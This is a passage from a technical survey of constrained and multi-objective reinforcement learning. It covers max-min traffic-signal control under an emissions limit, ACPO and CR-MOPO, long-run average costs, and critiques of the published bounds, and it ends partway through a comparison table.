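Li and colleagues check a policy's expected cost over one episode that starts from a reset. Without resets, each new policy, including the safe one, starts wherever the last one stopped, which may be a state it would almost never reach by itself. For example, a cautious driving controller may have an excellent safety record when starting from a standstill but be unable to avoid a crash if it takes over mid-skid.

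The long-run averages of the individual policies do not reveal this problem. Suppose the guard with two neighbouring sites may move on at most 5% of her steps. "Go to site 1 and stay" and "go to site 2 and stay" are both feasible, because under each her long-run average movement is zero. But if she switches between them every 10 steps, she moves on 10% of her steps and breaks the limit for as long as she keeps switching.

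In a unichain MDP, the expected cost of the first $n$ steps after a switch is

$$nJ_c(\pi)+h(s)-\mathbb{E}[h(s_n)],$$

where $s$ is the state at the switch and $h$ is the bias of the new policy's cost. Each switch can therefore add as much as the span of $h$ to the total cost. An agent that switched every $H$ steps, as in the episodic algorithm, could incur this extra cost every time, and its average would never settle below the limit.

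Agarwal and colleagues avoid this by switching rarely. Their agent makes a new plan only when it has doubled its visits to some state-action pair, so the number of plans grows with the logarithm of $T$. In the queue experiment, it makes at most about 1,400 plans in 500,000 steps. The ergodic assumption ensures that each new policy soon settles into its long-run behaviour, and the safety margin covers the extra cost until then. Aggarwal and colleagues point out that episodic methods don't need this assumption, because the system resets.

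Another option is to check the cost from the current state. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) does this for discounted costs in tasks that restart. Before each action, the agent adds the discounted cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following a known safe policy. If the sum reaches the budget, the safe policy takes over. This lets the agent switch policies in the middle of a run, but it relies on discounting to keep the total future cost finite.

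For a long-run average, the agent could instead track its total excess over the limit and add the safe policy's bias from the next state. A safe policy with slack $\delta$ and bias $h$ offsets the excess from one switch in about $\operatorname{span}(h)/\delta$ steps. On the invented road, the policy with the most slack has a span of about 1.5 worn periods, so it takes about 180 periods to offset one badly timed switch.

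## Traffic signals that share delay fairly under an emissions limit

A traffic signal that minimises total delay at a junction may keep one road waiting far longer than the others. In *Constrained Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, Park, Nam and colleagues (2026) train agents to do as well as possible on whichever goal is doing worst, while keeping other quantities within limits. They test this on simulated traffic signals, building heating and a walking robot. The method handles any number of goals and limits but uses discounted sums, so its guarantees do not cover long-run averages.

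### The worst-off goal

Suppose a main road meets a side road, and each day the controller picks one of two signal plans:

| Plan | Average wait, main road | Average wait, side road | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour the main road | 20 seconds | 100 seconds | 10 |
| Favour the side road | 80 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 |

If both waits count equally, the first plan is better because its waits total 120 seconds, compared with 140 for the second. Under the max-min criterion, only the longer wait matters. Using the first plan on 20% of days gives an average wait of 68 seconds on each road, and any other mixture makes the average wait longer on one of them. Whenever a Pareto optimal policy gives every goal the same value, it is the max-min solution, because a policy with a higher minimum would be better on every goal and so dominate it.

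Now suppose average emissions may be at most 13. The controller must then use the first plan on at least 40% of days, so the best average delays it can achieve are 56 seconds on the main road and 76 seconds on the side road.

The max-min criterion scores a plan only by its worst goal, so improvements to other goals do not raise the score. Suppose a pedestrian crossing fixes the side road's wait at 60 seconds, while the main road's wait is 60 seconds under one plan and 30 under another. The second plan dominates the first, but both have a longest wait of 60 seconds, so the criterion ranks them equally.

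### Turning the minimum into weights

The minimum has a kink wherever a different goal becomes the worst off. According to *Anchor-Changing Regularized Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), ordinary subgradient methods on such functions guarantee only an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. Park and colleagues remove the kinks by rewriting the problem.

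They use a discounted occupancy measure $\rho(s,a)$, the expected number of visits to each state-action pair, where a visit at time $t$ counts as $\gamma^t$. All discounted totals are linear in $\rho$. With an extra variable $b$ for the worst goal's total, the problem becomes

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{\rho\ge 0,\ b}\quad & b+\beta\sum_s\rho(s)\,H(\pi(\cdot|s))\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,r_k(s,a)\ge b\quad\text{for every goal } k,\\
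& \sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,c_j(s,a)\le d_j\quad\text{for every limit } j,\\
& \sum_a\rho(s',a)=\mu_0(s')+\gamma\sum_{s,a}\rho(s,a)\,P(s'|s,a)\quad\text{for every } s'.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\rho(s)=\sum_a\rho(s,a)$, and $\mu_0$ is the distribution of starting states. The entropy $H=-\sum_a\pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$ measures how randomly the policy acts, and $\beta$ is a small positive number.

Each limit has a multiplier $\lambda_j\ge0$. A goal works like a limit whose threshold $b$ is raised as far as possible, so each goal also has a multiplier, $w_k\ge0$, which is the penalty per unit of shortfall below $b$. Raising $b$ by 1 adds 1 to the objective and $\sum_k w_k$ to the penalties, so at the optimum the $w_k$ must sum to 1 and therefore act as weights on the goals.

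For fixed weights and prices, the agent has an ordinary problem with one reward. Its best policy chooses action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\beta)$, where

$$\begin{aligned}
Q(s,a)&=\sum_k w_kr_k(s,a)-\sum_j\lambda_jc_j(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s'),\\
v(s)&=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\beta\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The dual problem is to choose the weights and prices that minimise

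$$L(w,\lambda)=\sum_s\mu_0(s)\,v(s)+\sum_j\lambda_jd_j.$$

Under the Slater condition, its optimal value equals that of the original problem.

### Why the entropy term is there

Without an emissions limit, the correct weights for the two roads are 0.4 and 0.6. With these weights, both plans have a weighted wait of 68 seconds, which is the correct max-min value. But as in the server example, this tie does not determine how to mix the two plans.

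Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed the approach without constraints. They illustrated the problem with three actions that earn (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) on two goals. With equal weights the first two actions tie, and an agent that always takes one of them earns nothing on the other goal. Choosing each of the two half the time earns 1.5 on both goals on average. The entropy term makes the best policy unique, and for small $\beta$ that policy is close to this equal split.

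Adding the entropy term lowers the worst goal's total by at most $\beta\log A/(1-\gamma)$, where $A$ is the number of actions. But it does not rule out dominated policies, because it breaks ties in favour of randomness. In the pedestrian-crossing example, the exact solution uses each plan half the time for every $\beta>0$. The average wait on the main road is then 45 seconds, although it could be 30 without lengthening the wait on the side road.

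### How weights and prices move

The slopes of the dual objective are simple:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_k}=V_{r_k}(\pi),\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial\lambda_j}=d_j-V_{c_j}(\pi),$$

where $V_g(\pi)$ is the discounted total of $g$ under the current policy. That policy is already optimal for the current weights and prices, so adjusting it slightly has no first-order effect, and only the direct effect of the change remains. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses the same formula for limits alone.

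The agent therefore only has to evaluate its current policy. It updates

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-\eta V_{r_k}(\pi),\qquad \lambda_j\leftarrow\lambda_j+\eta\,\big(V_{c_j}(\pi)-d_j\big),$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. It then moves the weights to the nearest non-negative values that add up to 1 and sets any negative price to zero. The goal with the lowest total loses the least in the subtraction, so its weight grows relative to the others. The price of a limit rises while the policy breaks it.

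In the two-road example, treat each day as a separate one-step task, with rewards equal to minus the waits. Suppose the weights start equal, the price starts at zero and $\eta=0.001$. If $\beta$ is small, the agent almost always uses the first plan, with waits of 20 and 100 seconds. The first update raises the weights to 0.52 and 0.60, and subtracting 0.06 from each gives 0.46 and 0.54. The price stays at zero because emissions are only 10. After two more updates the weights are 0.38 and 0.62, and the second plan becomes better. Its emissions of 15 exceed the limit, so the price starts to rise.

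The process settles with all the weight on the side road and a penalty of about 8 seconds per unit of emissions. At that penalty, both plans score 180, since $100+8\times10=60+8\times15$. The emissions limit moved the weights from (0.4, 0.6) to (0, 1), so a designer could not have chosen the right weights before knowing the limit.

For finite MDPs, Park and colleagues prove that the weights and prices converge geometrically to their optimal values, apart from an error due to imperfect evaluation. Besides the Slater condition, the proof requires a state in which the actions' effects on the goals and costs differ in $K+m$ independent ways, which takes at least $K+m+1$ actions. With 16 goals and one limit, the traffic signal would need at least 18 actions, but it has 4, so only a weaker theorem applies. That theorem bounds the error in the dual objective by order $1/n$ after $n$ updates if the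 evaluation errors have a finite sum.

On small random MDPs with $\gamma=0.8$, the method's average error relative to the exact linear-programming value was 0.004. The error was 0.325 for an agent that ignored the limits and 0.657 for one that respected them but maximised the average goal. The other two agents solve different problems, so the comparison mainly confirms that both kinds of multiplier matter.

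### Sixteen lanes and a carbon dioxide limit

The traffic simulation comes from *Reward Dimension Reduction for Scalable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Park and Sung (2025) wanted a test with more than the usual two to four goals. Four roads meet at a junction, each with four inbound lanes. The agent chooses among four signal phases: north–south traffic going straight or right, north–south traffic turning left, and the same two for east–west traffic. It observes 37 numbers, including the current phase, how many vehicles are in each lane, and how many of those are almost stationary. Each of the 16 rewards is minus the total waiting time in one lane.

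Park and colleagues make traffic flow uneven and limit total carbon dioxide emissions to 70,000 (they give no unit). The agent makes a decision every 30 seconds, an episode lasts two and a half hours, and training takes 100,000 decisions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Fair and Environmentally Efficient Traffic Signal Controllers* (Haydari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) had already combined fairness and emissions in signal control.

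Two of the baselines maximise the average over lanes, one with the emissions limit and one without. Two others are max-min methods without limits. The first, from Park, Byeon and colleagues, estimates slopes by slightly perturbing the weights. The second, from Byeon, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Max-Min Criterion*, treats the choice of weights as a game against the agent. The results are averages over five runs:

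| Method | Emissions (limit 70,000) | Return of the worst lane |
|---|---|---|
| Random signals | 82,698 | −27,523 |
| Average over lanes, no limit | 77,757 | −20,434 |
| Average over lanes, with limit | 67,887 | −27,830 |
| Max-min, no limit, perturbed weights | 73,162 | −21,527 |
| Max-min, no limit, game | 88,748 | −19,700 |
| Max-min, with limit | 69,147 | −25,229 |

Only the two methods that include the emissions limit meet it. Of these, the max-min method has about 9% less waiting in the worst lane, probably in part because it uses 1,260 more units of the emissions allowance. Compared with the perturbed-weights method, the max-min method emits about 4,000 fewer units and adds about 3,700 to the worst lane's wait. At that rate, the extra 1,260 units would account for a little under half of its advantage over the other method that meets the limit.

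The evidence that max-min learning itself helps is also mixed. Without the emissions limit, maximising the average gave a better result for the worst lane than one of the two max-min methods did. With the limit, maximising the average did slightly worse than random signals, which suggests that this baseline trained poorly. The averaging baselines also use a different learning algorithm, and Park and colleagues do not report the spread across runs.

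A policy can be fair to lanes and still be unfair to drivers, because a lane with few cars can have a low total wait even if each driver waits a long time. The criterion also compares expected totals, so a policy that badly delays a different lane each day can look fair.

### Heating and walking

In the other two tests, the main comparison is again with a method that respects the limit but maximises the average goal:

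| Test | Limit | Cost, max-min | Cost, average | Worst return, max-min | Worst return, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | 180 | 178.7 | 171.4 | 639.8 | 620.9 |
| Robot | 50 | 28.3 | 47.8 | 92.2 | 83.0 |
| Robot, stricter limit | 40 | 36.5 | 36.8 | 92.9 | 78.8 |

In the building, the goals are comfort on the lower, middle and upper floors, and the limit is on energy use. If the weights on the goals stay equal instead of adapting, the lowest of the three returns falls to 626.7. If the penalty on energy use stays at zero, energy use rises to 200.7, which is over the limit.

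The robot has to move quickly in two directions, one of which has extra friction, without using too much energy. Its worst return is 11% higher than the baseline's under the looser limit and 18% higher under the stricter one. But the agent with the looser limit used less energy than the agent with the stricter one and did slightly worse. Loosening a limit cannot make the best achievable result worse, so at least one of the agents had not reached its optimum.

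### What long-run averages would change

A real junction runs continuously, and an annual emissions target is close to a limit on a long-run average. The traffic test uses a discount factor of $\gamma=0.99$, so emissions at the end of its two and a half hours count only about 5% as much as those at the start. The following analysis of the average-reward case is not a published result.

Most of the derivation still holds in the average-reward setting. The table $\rho$ becomes the long-run occupancy measure $\mu$, whose entries add up to 1, and $\gamma$ and $\mu_0$ drop out of the balance equations. The goals and limits are still linear, the entropy term is still concave, and the goal multipliers still add up to 1. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) proves that a related entropy problem with long-run balance constraints has no duality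 gap.

The equation for $v$ becomes

$$g+h(s)=\beta\log\sum_a\exp\!\Big(\tfrac1\beta\Big[\sum_k w_kr_k(s,a)-\sum_j\lambda_jc_j(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h(s')\Big]\Big),$$

where $g$ is the best average of the combined reward, including entropy, and $h$ is its bias. The dual problem minimises $g+\sum_j\lambda_jd_j$. Differentiating the equation with respect to $w_k$ gives

$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w_k}+\frac{\partial h(s)}{\partial w_k}=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\Big[r_k(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\frac{\partial h(s')}{\partial w_k}\Big].$$

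We average both sides over the long-run distribution of states under $\pi$. This distribution is the same one step later, so the terms with $h$ cancel and leave $\partial g/\partial w_k=J_{r_k}(\pi)$. Similarly, the slope with respect to the multiplier for constraint $j$ is $d_j-J_{c_j}(\pi)$. The updates therefore keep their form, with long-run averages in place of discounted totals.

The published constants do not carry over so easily:

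| Quantity | Growth as $\gamma$ approaches 1 |
|---|---|
| Bound on the loss from entropy | $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Bound on the error in the slopes, for a fixed error in $Q$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ |
| Bound on the curvature of $L$ | $1/(1-\gamma)^3$ |

The first bound grows only because discounted totals grow, and the loss per step is at most $\beta\log A$. The curvature bound is a more serious problem because the theorem sets the step size to the inverse of this bound, so raising $\gamma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes the step 1,000 times smaller.

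Much of this growth comes from the proof, which bounds each action's value by the largest possible total. The curvature depends on how much values vary between actions in the same state. In a unichain MDP these differences stay bounded as $\gamma$ approaches 1. If $R_i$ is the largest such difference for goal or cost $i$, the curvature of the average-reward dual is at most $\sum_iR_i^2/(4\beta)$.

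Discounting shrinks errors by a factor of $\gamma$ in each round of planning, and computing $h$ also requires a substitute for it. One substitute is to assume that the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs overlap by at least $\kappa>0$, so that each round shrinks the span of the error by a factor of $1-\kappa$. *Entropy-Regularized Mean-Field Games with Average-Reward Criterion* (2026) uses span contractions for games with many agents. Queues at a junction change by only a few cars per step, so such an overlap could appear only over many steps.

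The junction does not satisfy the unichain assumption, which would be the simplest replacement for discounting. Its state includes the current signal phase, so a controller that never changes phase stays in whichever one it starts in. A finite model with random arrivals would still normally be weakly communicating, because the controller can always choose another phase. In such a model, the entropy term gives every action a positive probability, so the agent keeps returning to every state that is not transient under all policies, and the slope formulas hold for any fixed $\beta>0$.

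The constants can still be very large. Suppose the guard with two sites maximises the smaller of her two coverages. With the entropy term, her best policy moves with probability $1/(1+e^{1/(2\beta)})$ at each step, so her visits last about 149 steps on average when $\beta=0.1$ and about 22,000 when $\beta=0.05$, the value used in all three larger tests. The differences $R_i$ grow in proportion to visit length, so learning quickly gets harder as $\beta$ is reduced to approach the true max-min value.

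In a multichain MDP, the entropy term can rule out the best policy. If the guard cannot return from site 2, then for every $\beta>0$ the term makes her eventually leave site 1, which excludes the coin toss described earlier.

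## Simulated robots with neural-network policies

A walking robot's state consists of dozens of joint angles and speeds, so no table can list all its states. Engineers instead represent the policy with a neural network, a formula with thousands of adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns a state into action probabilities. They cannot optimise such a policy with a linear programme, so they improve the network in small steps.

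*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2023) introduces Average-Constrained Policy Optimization, which maximises one long-run average reward under any number of limits on average costs, although its tests use one limit at a time. *Safe and Balanced* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) handles several goals as well as limits, but uses discounted sums instead of long-run averages.

### Predicting the effect of a small change

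Both methods rely on the advantage of an action. This is how much more of a reward or cost $g$ the agent collects in total if it takes action $a$ once in state $s$ and then returns to its current policy $\pi$, compared with following $\pi$ throughout. For long-run averages,

$$A_g(s,a)=g(s,a)-J_g(\pi)+\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,h(s')-h(s),$$

where $h$ is the bias of $\pi$. Averaging both sides over the long run of a new policy $\pi'$ cancels the bias terms, as in the traffic section, and leaves

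$$J_g(\pi')-J_g(\pi)=\sum_s x_{\pi'}(s)\sum_a\pi'(a|s)\,A_g(s,a),$$

where $x_{\pi'}(s)$ is the fraction of time that $\pi'$ spends in state $s$. The equation is exact in a unichain MDP, but the agent can't measure $x_{\pi'}$ without running the new policy. Trust-region methods therefore use the current fractions $x_\pi$ instead and keep $\pi'$ close to $\pi$.

Suppose the server from the first section runs fast with probability 0.25 when it is cool. It is then hot 20% of the time and finishes 1.4 jobs per step. Running fast once instead of slowly gains 1.6 jobs in total and adds 0.8 hot steps. The server is cool 80% of the time, so raising the probability by 0.01 should add $0.8\times0.8\times0.01=0.0064$ to the share of time it is hot. That share can rise by 0.05 before reaching its limit of 0.25, so the predicted maximum probability is about 0.328. At that probability, the server would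 be hot 24.7% of the time, slightly less than predicted, because running fast more often leaves it cool less often.

The error can also make a policy look safer than it is. Suppose a warehouse robot moves between two aisles, one of which is busy with people, and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in the busy aisle. In either aisle it can dawdle, which takes it to the other aisle with probability 0.005, or hurry, which raises that probability to 0.995. At present it always dawdles in the empty aisle and hurries 1% of the time in the busy one, so it spends 25% of its time in the busy aisle. If it stopped hurrying altogether, that share would rise to 50%, but the predicted share is only 38%.

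### Why the discounted guarantee breaks down

For discounted rewards, a standard theorem bounds this error. Let $D$ be the average change in action probabilities between the two policies (half the sum of the absolute changes in each state, averaged over the states that $\pi$ visits). Let $M$ be the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected advantage under $\pi'$. In rewards per step, the improvement is at least

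$$\text{predicted improvement}-\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,M\,D.$$

The predicted improvement is never more than $M$, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement once $D$ exceeds $(1-\gamma)/2\gamma$. This threshold is about 0.5 percentage points at $\gamma=0.99$ and 0.05 at $\gamma=0.999$. Zhang and Ross (2021) prove in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* that the bound goes to minus infinity as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

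They replace the factor $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ with $\kappa-1$, which depends on the system. Here $\kappa$ is the largest value of Kemeny's constant under any policy. For a given policy, Kemeny's constant minus 1 is the expected number of steps to reach a state picked at random in proportion to how often the policy visits it. This number is the same from every starting state. It is small when the chain mixes quickly, meaning that the agent's starting state soon has little effect on where it is. It is at most 2 for the server but can be 100 for the warehouse robot. The proof assumes an ergodic MDP.

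The bound also applies to costs, with the sign reversed. For the warehouse robot that stops hurrying, the bound puts the busy share at no more than 63%, and the true share is 50%.

Zhang and Ross used this result to adapt TRPO (trust region policy optimisation), a widely used method for discounted rewards, to average rewards. They tested both versions on simulated robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo, with one reward and no limits. A robot that fell during training received a penalty of 100 and started again from a random state. On the hardest task, humanoid running, the average-reward version scored 50% more than the best discounted version over 1,000 steps and about ten times as much over 10,000. The discounted humanoid ran faster at first, but half of its ten test runs ended in a fall within about 450 steps. All ten runs of the average-reward humanoid lasted the full 10,000 steps.

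Raising TRPO's discount factor did not close the gap or reliably improve its performance. TRPO did best at 0.95 on the humanoid and at 0.99 on the other two robots.

### One update of ACPO

ACPO starts each update by running the current policy for a batch of steps, 2,500 in the tests. From this batch it estimates the average reward, the average of each cost, and their advantages. A second neural network, the critic, estimates the bias for the reward, and a third estimates it for the cost.

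Slow mixing also makes cost estimates from a batch less accurate. If the warehouse robot always dawdles, a batch of 2,500 steps contains about 12 moves between aisles, and the typical error in its measured busy share is 0.14. For the server at its best feasible policy, the typical error in the measured share of hot time is 0.012.

The agent then looks for a small change $u$ in the network's parameters. Let $g$ be the gradient of the predicted reward, the direction in parameter space in which it rises fastest, and let $a_j$ be the corresponding gradient for cost $j$. With $e_j$ as the current excess over limit $j$ (negative if there is slack), the local problem is

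$$\begin{aligned}
\max_u\quad & g^\top u\\
\text{subject to}\quad & e_j+a_j^\top u\le 0\quad\text{for every limit } j,\\
& \tfrac12u^\top Hu\le\zeta.
\end{aligned}$$

The last line is the trust region. The matrix $H$ converts a change in parameters into an approximate change in behaviour, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two probability distributions differ. The network may have thousands of parameters, but the dual problem has only $m+1$ unknowns: one multiplier for each limit and one for the trust region.

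The tests used $\zeta=10^{-4}$, a very cautious setting that limits the average change in action probabilities to about 0.7 percentage points per update. The server would need about a dozen updates to go from a probability of 0.25 to the optimal one third.

If the policy is already well over a limit, no change inside the trust region may be enough to meet it. With one limit, this happens when

$$e>\sqrt{2\zeta\,a^\top H^{-1}a},$$

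since the right side is the largest predicted reduction in cost that the region allows. ACPO then takes a recovery step instead:

$$u=-\sqrt{2\zeta}\left[t\,\frac{H^{-1}a}{\sqrt{a^\top H^{-1}a}}+(1-t)\,\frac{H^{-1}g}{\sqrt{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\right].$$

The step only reduces the cost at $t=1$, while at $t=0$ it reduces the reward, on the theory that less rewarding behaviour is usually safer. Agnihotri and colleagues say that including the reward helps keep the new policy's performance close to the old one's, but for small steps it moves performance further away. If the two gradients have a correlation of 0.5 (measured through $H^{-1}$), a step with $t=0.75$ removes 12.5% less cost than one with $t=1$ and loses 25% more reward. In the experiments, $t=0.75$ and $t=1$ worked best among the values tried.

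After proposing a step, ACPO uses the batch to check whether the step meets the limit. If not, it shortens the step by a quarter and tries again, up to ten times, and makes no update if every attempt fails. Taken literally, this rule could prevent recovery, because when no nearby policy meets the limit, a shorter step won't either. The outline of the algorithm requires the step to meet the limit only approximately, which would avoid the problem if the tolerance is wide enough.

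The recovery formula covers only one limit. With several, the agent would also have to decide which cost to reduce first, and reducing one may increase another.

### How far an update can exceed a limit

Agnihotri and colleagues state that after an update, each average cost satisfies

$$J_{c_j}\le d_j+\sqrt{2(\zeta+V)}\;\sigma M_c,$$

where $V$ is the square of the largest excess before the update, $M_c$ is the largest expected cost advantage in any state, and $\sigma$ measures mixing. They define $\sigma$ as the largest value of $1/\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ ranges over the eigenvalues of the policy's transition matrix other than 1. This is much smaller than Kemeny's constant in slow systems, so the bound looks tighter than that of Zhang and Ross.

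However, the warehouse robot is a counterexample to the lemma behind the violation bound, so the bound is unproven as it stands. If the robot always dawdles, the second eigenvalue is 0.99, so $\sigma=10$, while $\kappa-1=100$. With $\sigma$ in place of $\kappa-1$, the lemma implies that the robot that stops hurrying spends at most 40% of its time in the busy aisle, but it spends 50%. In a chain with two states, the shift in long-run time is proportional to $1/(1-\lambda)$, without the square root in $\sigma$.

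The argument does work with the factor of Zhang and Ross. If the agent solves the local problem exactly, the predicted cost is within the limit, and the error in the prediction is at most $2(\kappa-1)M_cD$. The trust region keeps $D$ below $\sqrt{\zeta/2}$, so

$$J_{c_j}\le d_j+\sqrt{2\zeta}\,(\kappa-1)\,M_c.$$

The excess does not build up across updates because the agent measures its costs afresh each time. At $\zeta=10^{-4}$, the excess is at most $0.03M_c$ for the server and $1.4M_c$ for the warehouse robot, and the latter could be more than the whole range of the cost. The bound leaves out sampling error, which is large in the same slow systems.

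Zhang and Ross had already pointed out in 2021 that their theorem gives such a guarantee for average costs and that existing constrained methods could use it. ACPO mainly adds a complete algorithm with a recovery step, and tests of its performance.

### Tests of ACPO

The tests cover four tasks. A simulated point or a four-legged "ant" performs the first two, and the others are traffic simulations:

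| Task | Reward | Limit | Numbers observed | Numbers controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Moving around a circle | Straying too far out | 9 (point), 32 (ant) | 2 (point), 8 (ant) |
| Gather | Collecting green balls | Collecting red balls | 9 (point), 32 (ant) | 2 (point), 8 (ant) |
| Grid | Traffic flow through nine junctions | Lights staying red for over 5 seconds | 96 | 4 |
| Bottleneck | Vehicles passing a merge | Other vehicles staying slow for over 10 seconds | 71 | 16 |

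Each agent trained for 100,000 steps, and the results are averages over five training runs. After every 1,000 training steps, Agnihotri and colleagues measured the average reward and cost over ten test runs of 1,000 steps each.

ACPO stayed close to its limit on the Gather task. With the point agent, its average reward was 52.5% higher than that of CPO, the discounted method it is modelled on, and 36.1% higher than that of PCPO, a variant of CPO. With the ant agent, the gains were 41.1% over CPO and 61.5% over PCPO. ACPO exceeded its limits more often on Grid and Bottleneck, which Agnihotri and colleagues attribute to the complexity of the behaviour the agent has to learn. They still judge its combination of reward and cost better than every baseline's.

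Two of the baselines, PPO and the average-reward version of TRPO, have no built-in way to handle limits, so Agnihotri and colleagues gave each a fixed penalty weight. None of the weights they tried kept either baseline within the limit in the ant's Gather task, Grid or Bottleneck. This is weak evidence against penalties in general, because a method that adjusts its multiplier during training can reach compromises that no fixed weight produces, as in the server example.

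The comparison with CPO and PCPO is also less clear than it looks from the percentages. Both methods used a discount factor of 0.999, whereas the robots that Zhang and Ross trained with discounting did best at 0.95 or 0.99. Part of ACPO's lead may therefore come from a poor choice of discount factor for CPO and PCPO. Testing CPO at several discount factors, all scored on long-run averages, would show how much that choice matters.

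The test runs also leave out the random noise that the agent adds to the network's average action during training. The measured cost is therefore that of a slightly different policy from the one that the algorithm kept near its cost limit.

### When goals pull in different directions

Each goal has its own gradient, and a step along one goal's gradient harms another goal whenever the angle between their gradients is more than 90 degrees. A goal with a much larger gradient than the others can also dominate the weighted sum of gradients.

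For example, suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its two goals are $(4,0)$ and $(-1,1)$. With equal weights, the average gradient points along $(3,1)$. A small step in this direction raises the first goal by 12 units and lowers the second by 2, where the size of a unit depends on the step length. A step of the same length along $(1,3)$ would raise the first by 4 and the second by 2.

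The algorithm of Gu and colleagues, called CR-MOPO, looks for such directions. With weights $w_k$, gradients $g_k$ and weighted average gradient $\bar g=\sum_k w_kg_k$, it chooses the step direction $u$ that solves

$$\max_u\ \min_k\ \Big\{w_k\,g_k^\top u-\frac{\psi_1}{2}u^\top Hu-\frac{\psi_2}{2}\|u-\bar g\|^2\Big\}.$$

The first term favours the goal that would gain least. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, as in ACPO, and the third keeps the direction near the weighted average gradient. In the example, setting $H$ to the identity matrix and $\psi_2$ to 0.5 gives exactly the direction $(1,3)$. If $\psi_2$ is above 1, the average gradient has too much influence and the second goal gets worse again, so the method reduces conflict but doesn't always remove it.

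The agent computes the gradients and their weights from the same random data, so errors in the two are correlated and bias the step. CR-MOPO can reduce this bias by changing the weights only slowly from one update to the next.

Handling conflict changes how learning proceeds but doesn't determine which compromise is best. Gu and colleagues acknowledge recent evidence that plain weighted sums can be competitive when there are no constraints.

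### Repairing one limit at a time

CR-MOPO uses no multipliers. Before each update, it estimates every cost and compares it with the limit plus a tolerance $\beta$. If all the costs pass, it updates the policy to improve performance on the goals. Otherwise, it updates the policy to lower any one of the failing costs, without regard to the goals. It picks its final policy at random from all those that passed the check.

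This is easy to implement because nobody has to tune how fast the multipliers change, but it relies on the limits being compatible. In the workshop with a noisy and a dusty machine, if noise and dust were each limited to 0.4, the algorithm would alternate forever between reducing noise and reducing dust, and no policy would pass a strict check.

Gu and colleagues prove a guarantee for finite MDPs with discounted rewards. After $T$ updates with $K$ goals, $S$ states and $A$ actions, the expected violation of each limit is at most

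$$\beta=O\!\left(\frac{K B_1\sqrt{SA}}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt T}\right),$$

where $B_1$ bounds the weights on the gradients. The error in the goals is at most $\beta/B_2$, where $B_2$ is a lower bound on the sum of these weights. The proof assumes that both bounds exist.

The theorem compares the final policy with an optimal safe one and defines the error as the smallest shortfall on any goal, so the shortfalls on the other goals can be large. In the pedestrian-crossing example from the traffic section, a plan that makes the main road wait 60 seconds instead of 30 would have zero error, because the side road waits equally long under both plans. Gu and colleagues describe the result as finding a safe Pareto optimal policy, but the theorem supports only the weaker property that no safe policy is clearly better on every goal.

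The bound also gives no guarantee for long-run averages. Even when costs are measured per step, it grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$ when $\gamma$ approaches 1. By this bound, at the tests' discount factor of 0.995, a problem with two goals, 8 states and 2 actions would need about 26 billion updates to bring the violation below 1% of the highest possible cost, if $B_1$ is 1 and ignoring other constants. The networks in the tests learn far faster, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

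### Robots with two goals and one limit

Gu and colleagues built a set of test tasks in MuJoCo, most with two goals and each with one limit. One robot has to run at a target speed and save energy while keeping its head close to a set height. Others have to move forward and stay upright within an energy limit, and a robot arm has to reach an object and push it to a target. Agents trained for 500 rounds. In most tasks they ignored the limit for the first 40 rounds, so the tests measure the safety of the final policy, not safety during learning.

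They compared the method with LP3, an earlier method from DeepMind that adjusts the weight on each limit as it learns. Both methods had a cost limit of 1.5:

| Robot | Goal | CR-MOPO | LP3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | Moving | Over 800 | Over 250 |
| Walker | Height | Over 600 | About 800 |
| Humanoid | Moving left | At least 400 | About 400 |
| Humanoid | Moving forward | About 600 | About 300 |

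Gu and colleagues call their results significantly better, which is fair for the humanoid. On the walker, neither method dominates, since LP3 does better on height. They suggest that CR-MOPO may do well because it pushes its policies to the cost limit. If so, part of its lead comes from using more of the permitted cost.

An agent working this close to the limit keeps crossing it and stepping back, so it uses updates for repairs instead of improving performance on its goals. Gu and colleagues therefore also tried a softer version that treats the cost as an additional goal, to keep the agent further inside the safe region. On the running robot with a strict limit of 0.005, they report that both versions beat CRPO, which has the same kind of repair step but adds the goals into a single sum.

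### Several limits at once

Agnihotri's December 2025 thesis restates ACPO and adds e-COP, a method for episodes of fixed length. In such tasks the best action depends on how much time is left, so e-COP learns a separate policy for each time step. It penalises any predicted excess over a limit. This penalty switches on abruptly at the limit, which makes learning unstable there, so e-COP adds a quadratic term to smooth the change. It also avoids inverting $H$, which the thesis describes as a computational burden for ACPO and similar methods. One test enforces two limits together, at 10 and 25, and compares the result with enforcing only one.

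Park and colleagues' max-min method from the traffic section also trains neural networks with several goals. The four methods cover different parts of the problem:

| Method | Goals in tests | Limits tested together | Criterion | Treatment of limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | 1 | 1 | Long-run averages | Part of each local problem |
| CR-MOPO | 2 or 3 | 1 | Discounted sums | Separate repair steps |
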